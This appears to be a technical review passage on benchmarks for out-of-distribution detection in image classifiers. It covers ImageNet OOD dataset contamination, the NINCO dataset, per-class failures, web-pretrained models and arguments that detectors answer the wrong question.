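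A detector that is unaffected by image corruption does badly on the test by Mucsányi and colleagues and well on the full-spectrum test. Neither test gives a detector a higher score for accepting only the altered images that the classifier labels correctly.

Version 1.5 formally defines a source of images as OOD if nearly all of its images fall where the training source has almost none. Read literally, this would make heavily corrupted images of dogs OOD, since clean photographs almost never look like that, but the full-spectrum benchmark labels them ID because of their class. The class-based rule is easier to apply, but it depends on the OOD images showing none of the known classes.

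### Known classes among the OOD images

For ImageNet, the assumption that OOD test images show none of the training classes often fails. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets and counted those that showed one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ignoring unclear cases.

| OOD dataset | Images showing a known class | Edition of OpenOOD that uses it with ImageNet |
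|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | – |
| Species | 57.0% | First |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 1.5, near |
| COOD, from Galil and colleagues | 38.2% | – |
| Textures | 25.6% | Both |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | First |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Both |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Both |

With 400 images, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so the high figures aren't due to sampling error. The paper on the first version of OpenOOD describes its ImageNet datasets as carefully cleaned, but more than half of the sampled Species images were contaminated.

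Some overlaps with ImageNet should have been clear from the class names, since Places has a class called hayfield and ImageNet has one called hay. Others are visible only in the picture, such as a table knife next to a plate, which is an ImageNet class. ImageNet-O has a further problem because its creators picked images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. This explains why softmax scores did no better than chance on it in the DDU comparison.

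### What contamination does to a perfect detector

Suppose a test set has 100 supposed OOD images, and 40 of them show a known class. A perfect detector ranks the other 60 above every ID image and treats the 40 like ordinary ID images. Against a random ID image, each of the 60 wins and each of the 40 wins half the time, so the measured AUROC is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

With ID as the positive class, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so it also accepts 38 of the 40, and the FPR95 is 38%. The effect is much worse with OOD as the positive class, as in version 1.5. To catch 95 of the 100 images, the detector must flag the 60 real OOD images and 35 of the other 40. That threshold also flags 35/40 of all ID images, so the FPR95 is 87.5%.

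The same calculation for other shares of contaminated images gives the following results, all for a perfect detector.

| Contaminated share | AUROC | FPR95, ID positive | FPR95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 19% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 38% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 70% | 57% | 91.7% |

A worse detector can score better than the perfect one on such a test. Suppose it accepts 5 of the 60 real OOD images and rejects 30 of the other 40, perhaps because the known object is in the background. It then accepts 15 of the 100 images, so its ID-positive FPR95 is 15%, compared with 38% for the perfect detector.

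In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the contaminated images from their samples. For a vision transformer on Species, the ID-positive FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with maximum softmax and 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated images had therefore made both detectors look worse and made Mahalanobis distance's lead over maximum softmax look smaller.

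The problem also affects the near-OOD average in version 1.5, which still includes SSB-hard. If 41.6% of that dataset is contaminated, a perfect detector would score about 79% on it and 100% on a clean NINCO, for an average of roughly 90%. The 82.2% for ASH with AugMix may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks. This estimate is rough because an image with a half-hidden known object is harder to recognise than an ordinary ID image.

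### How Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO

Their replacement test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are plant, animal and fungus species, and the rest include foods, places and household objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues first checked whether each class could overlap with an ImageNet class under any reading of that class's name. They left out the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because ImageNet has a class called orangutan, even though the scientific name given for that class refers only to the Bornean species.

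They then inspected every image themselves. Each image appeared with the five classes that a vision transformer rated most likely, because nobody can keep all 1,000 classes in mind. They removed the image if a known object was even partly visible, if they weren't sure, or if the OOD object was missing, as in wildlife photographs, which often show only tracks or remains. An image could still contain a known object that the network didn't list and the inspectors missed, but the procedure is much stricter than filtering by class name.

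The rankings changed on the new NINCO images. For a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, ViM, which combines features and logits, ranked first on the older datasets. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance ranked first, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. These changes don't come only from removing contamination, because NINCO's images also differ in content from the older ones. The before-and-after tests on Places and Species are better evidence of the effect of contamination.

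No method was best in every case here either. Mahalanobis distance lowered the average FPR95 from 51.9% to 27.5% for that transformer, but raised it from 72.4% to 85.9% for a ResNet-50. Relative Mahalanobis was more dependable and improved on maximum softmax for most networks.

### What an average hides

The transformer with Mahalanobis distance was the best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, averaging an FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, but it hardly worked on some of them.

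| NINCO class | Images accepted as ID | Usual confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |
| Average of the other 59 classes | 23% | – |

The five named classes barely change the average. The 27.5% figure would not help someone who needs to detect an unfamiliar species of seal, and it may be too pessimistic for someone who expects very different images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class.

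They also tested the detectors on simple artificial images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, although they were among the best detectors on real photographs. This is a serious weakness because a blocked or broken camera produces images like these. Averaging these results with those for photographs would have hidden it.

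### Networks pretrained on web data

Pretraining improved results on NINCO more than most changes of detection score did. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K had an average FPR95 of 57.1% with its best detection score, about twice that of the same type of model pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The pretrained model had an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 85.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with its best detection score.

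The pretrained network may already have seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, as with the transformer that Haas and colleagues listed. Bitterwolf and colleagues split the NINCO classes by whether ImageNet-21K includes them and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. Results on the fur seal images also suggest that having seen a class isn't enough for a detector to reject it. A classifier for all the ImageNet-21K classes recognised 92% of those images as fur seals, but the pretrained detector for ImageNet-1K accepted 98% of them as ID.

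Deciding which images count as OOD is harder for models trained on images from the web. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so it has no fixed list of training classes, and nobody can check each test image against everything it saw. By the usual class-based rule, a fur seal is still OOD for an ImageNet-1K classifier built on CLIP, because it isn't one of the ImageNet-1K classes. But the test now measures whether the network can tell that a possibly familiar object isn't on the list it was given, rather than whether it can recognise something unlike its training data. Both are reasonable things to want, but a high score on this test is poor evidence that the network can recognise unfamiliar objects.

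The results for these models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers that used vision transformers of the same size. CLIP, which can classify from the class names alone, was much better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images but not clearly better on near-OOD ones. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was better than the ordinary classifier on both once a linear classifier for ImageNet was added. On NINCO, the larger version of CLIP had an FPR95 of 67.1% when used with class names alone, which was worse than several networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

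Detectors designed for CLIP could change this. Zhang and colleagues note that most existing scores don't work with CLIP, and that the only score designed for it at the time was essentially maximum softmax.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a more basic objection, which better test images wouldn't resolve. Feature-based detectors check whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based detectors check whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Neither checks whether the image came from a different source from the training images.

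One experiment trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks and treated dogs as OOD. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

The features of larger networks also fail to separate ID and OOD images completely. For each network, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two using labelled examples of both. They treat its remaining error on new images as irreducible for any feature-based detector. This error was over 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model. One of the main OOD datasets was ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

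"Irreducible" is too strong, since the test rules out only a linear boundary in the last layer's features. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate more of the images. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but finding those directions required the OOD images. Directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so this method doesn't suit a detector that must work on unknown images.

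The evidence against logit-based scores is more mixed. ImageNet photographs that show several known classes naturally make a classifier unsure, and separating them from ImageNet-OOD gave an AUROC of only about 60%. This seems a fair test, because the photographs were chosen using human labels. Every logit-based score also did about as well as chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. In some of these apparent failures, the classifier may therefore have correctly recognised a zebra.

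The paper also describes problems with the usual remedies. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but made the classifier more than 10% less accurate on altered images of known classes, whereas full-spectrum testing rewards accuracy on such images. Adding an explicit "other" class worked only when its training examples resembled the later OOD images. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

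Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and with unlimited training data it would vanish, although images of other classes would still exist. This is a good argument against defining OOD by epistemic uncertainty, but it applies less to the ensembles people use in practice, because their training sets are far from unlimited.

Modelling the density of the training images doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each image is a single number, with ID values drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values from one around 2, both with variance 1. The best model of the ID data is centred on 0, and flagging numbers with low density under it gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns lower density to larger numbers and gets 92.1%. The correct density does worse because it also flags very negative numbers, which are rare but more likely to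 be ID than OOD. Choosing to flag only large numbers requires some knowledge of the OOD data, which is why Cottier's ideal score uses two densities.

### The case for the present task

The case against classifiers in particular is weaker if every method needs some assumption about the OOD images. Relying on a classifier's features is then one assumption among several, and a benchmark can measure how well it holds. It often holds fairly well. For example, ASH distinguishes far-OOD images from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 95.7%, although nobody trained the network for that purpose. The cat and dog experiment used only three classes, whereas a classifier for 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions, some of which will also separate new objects from known ones.

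A simple score takes almost no computation, and a warning that catches many unfamiliar images is better than none if the false alarms are tolerable. But it would be a mistake to treat a missing warning as evidence that an image is familiar, because 98% of the fur seal images would be misjudged that way.

The paper's advice is compatible with this. It recommends deciding first whether a system should cope with altered images or flag them, and says that pretraining on many classes helps. It also says an "other" class can work if its examples represent what the system will encounter. A hospital that knows which kinds of unsuitable scans turn up could collect some for training and keep others for testing. An autonomous car encounters something different each time, so its designers can't make such a list, and results on any fixed set of OOD images will be a weaker guide to how it will perform.
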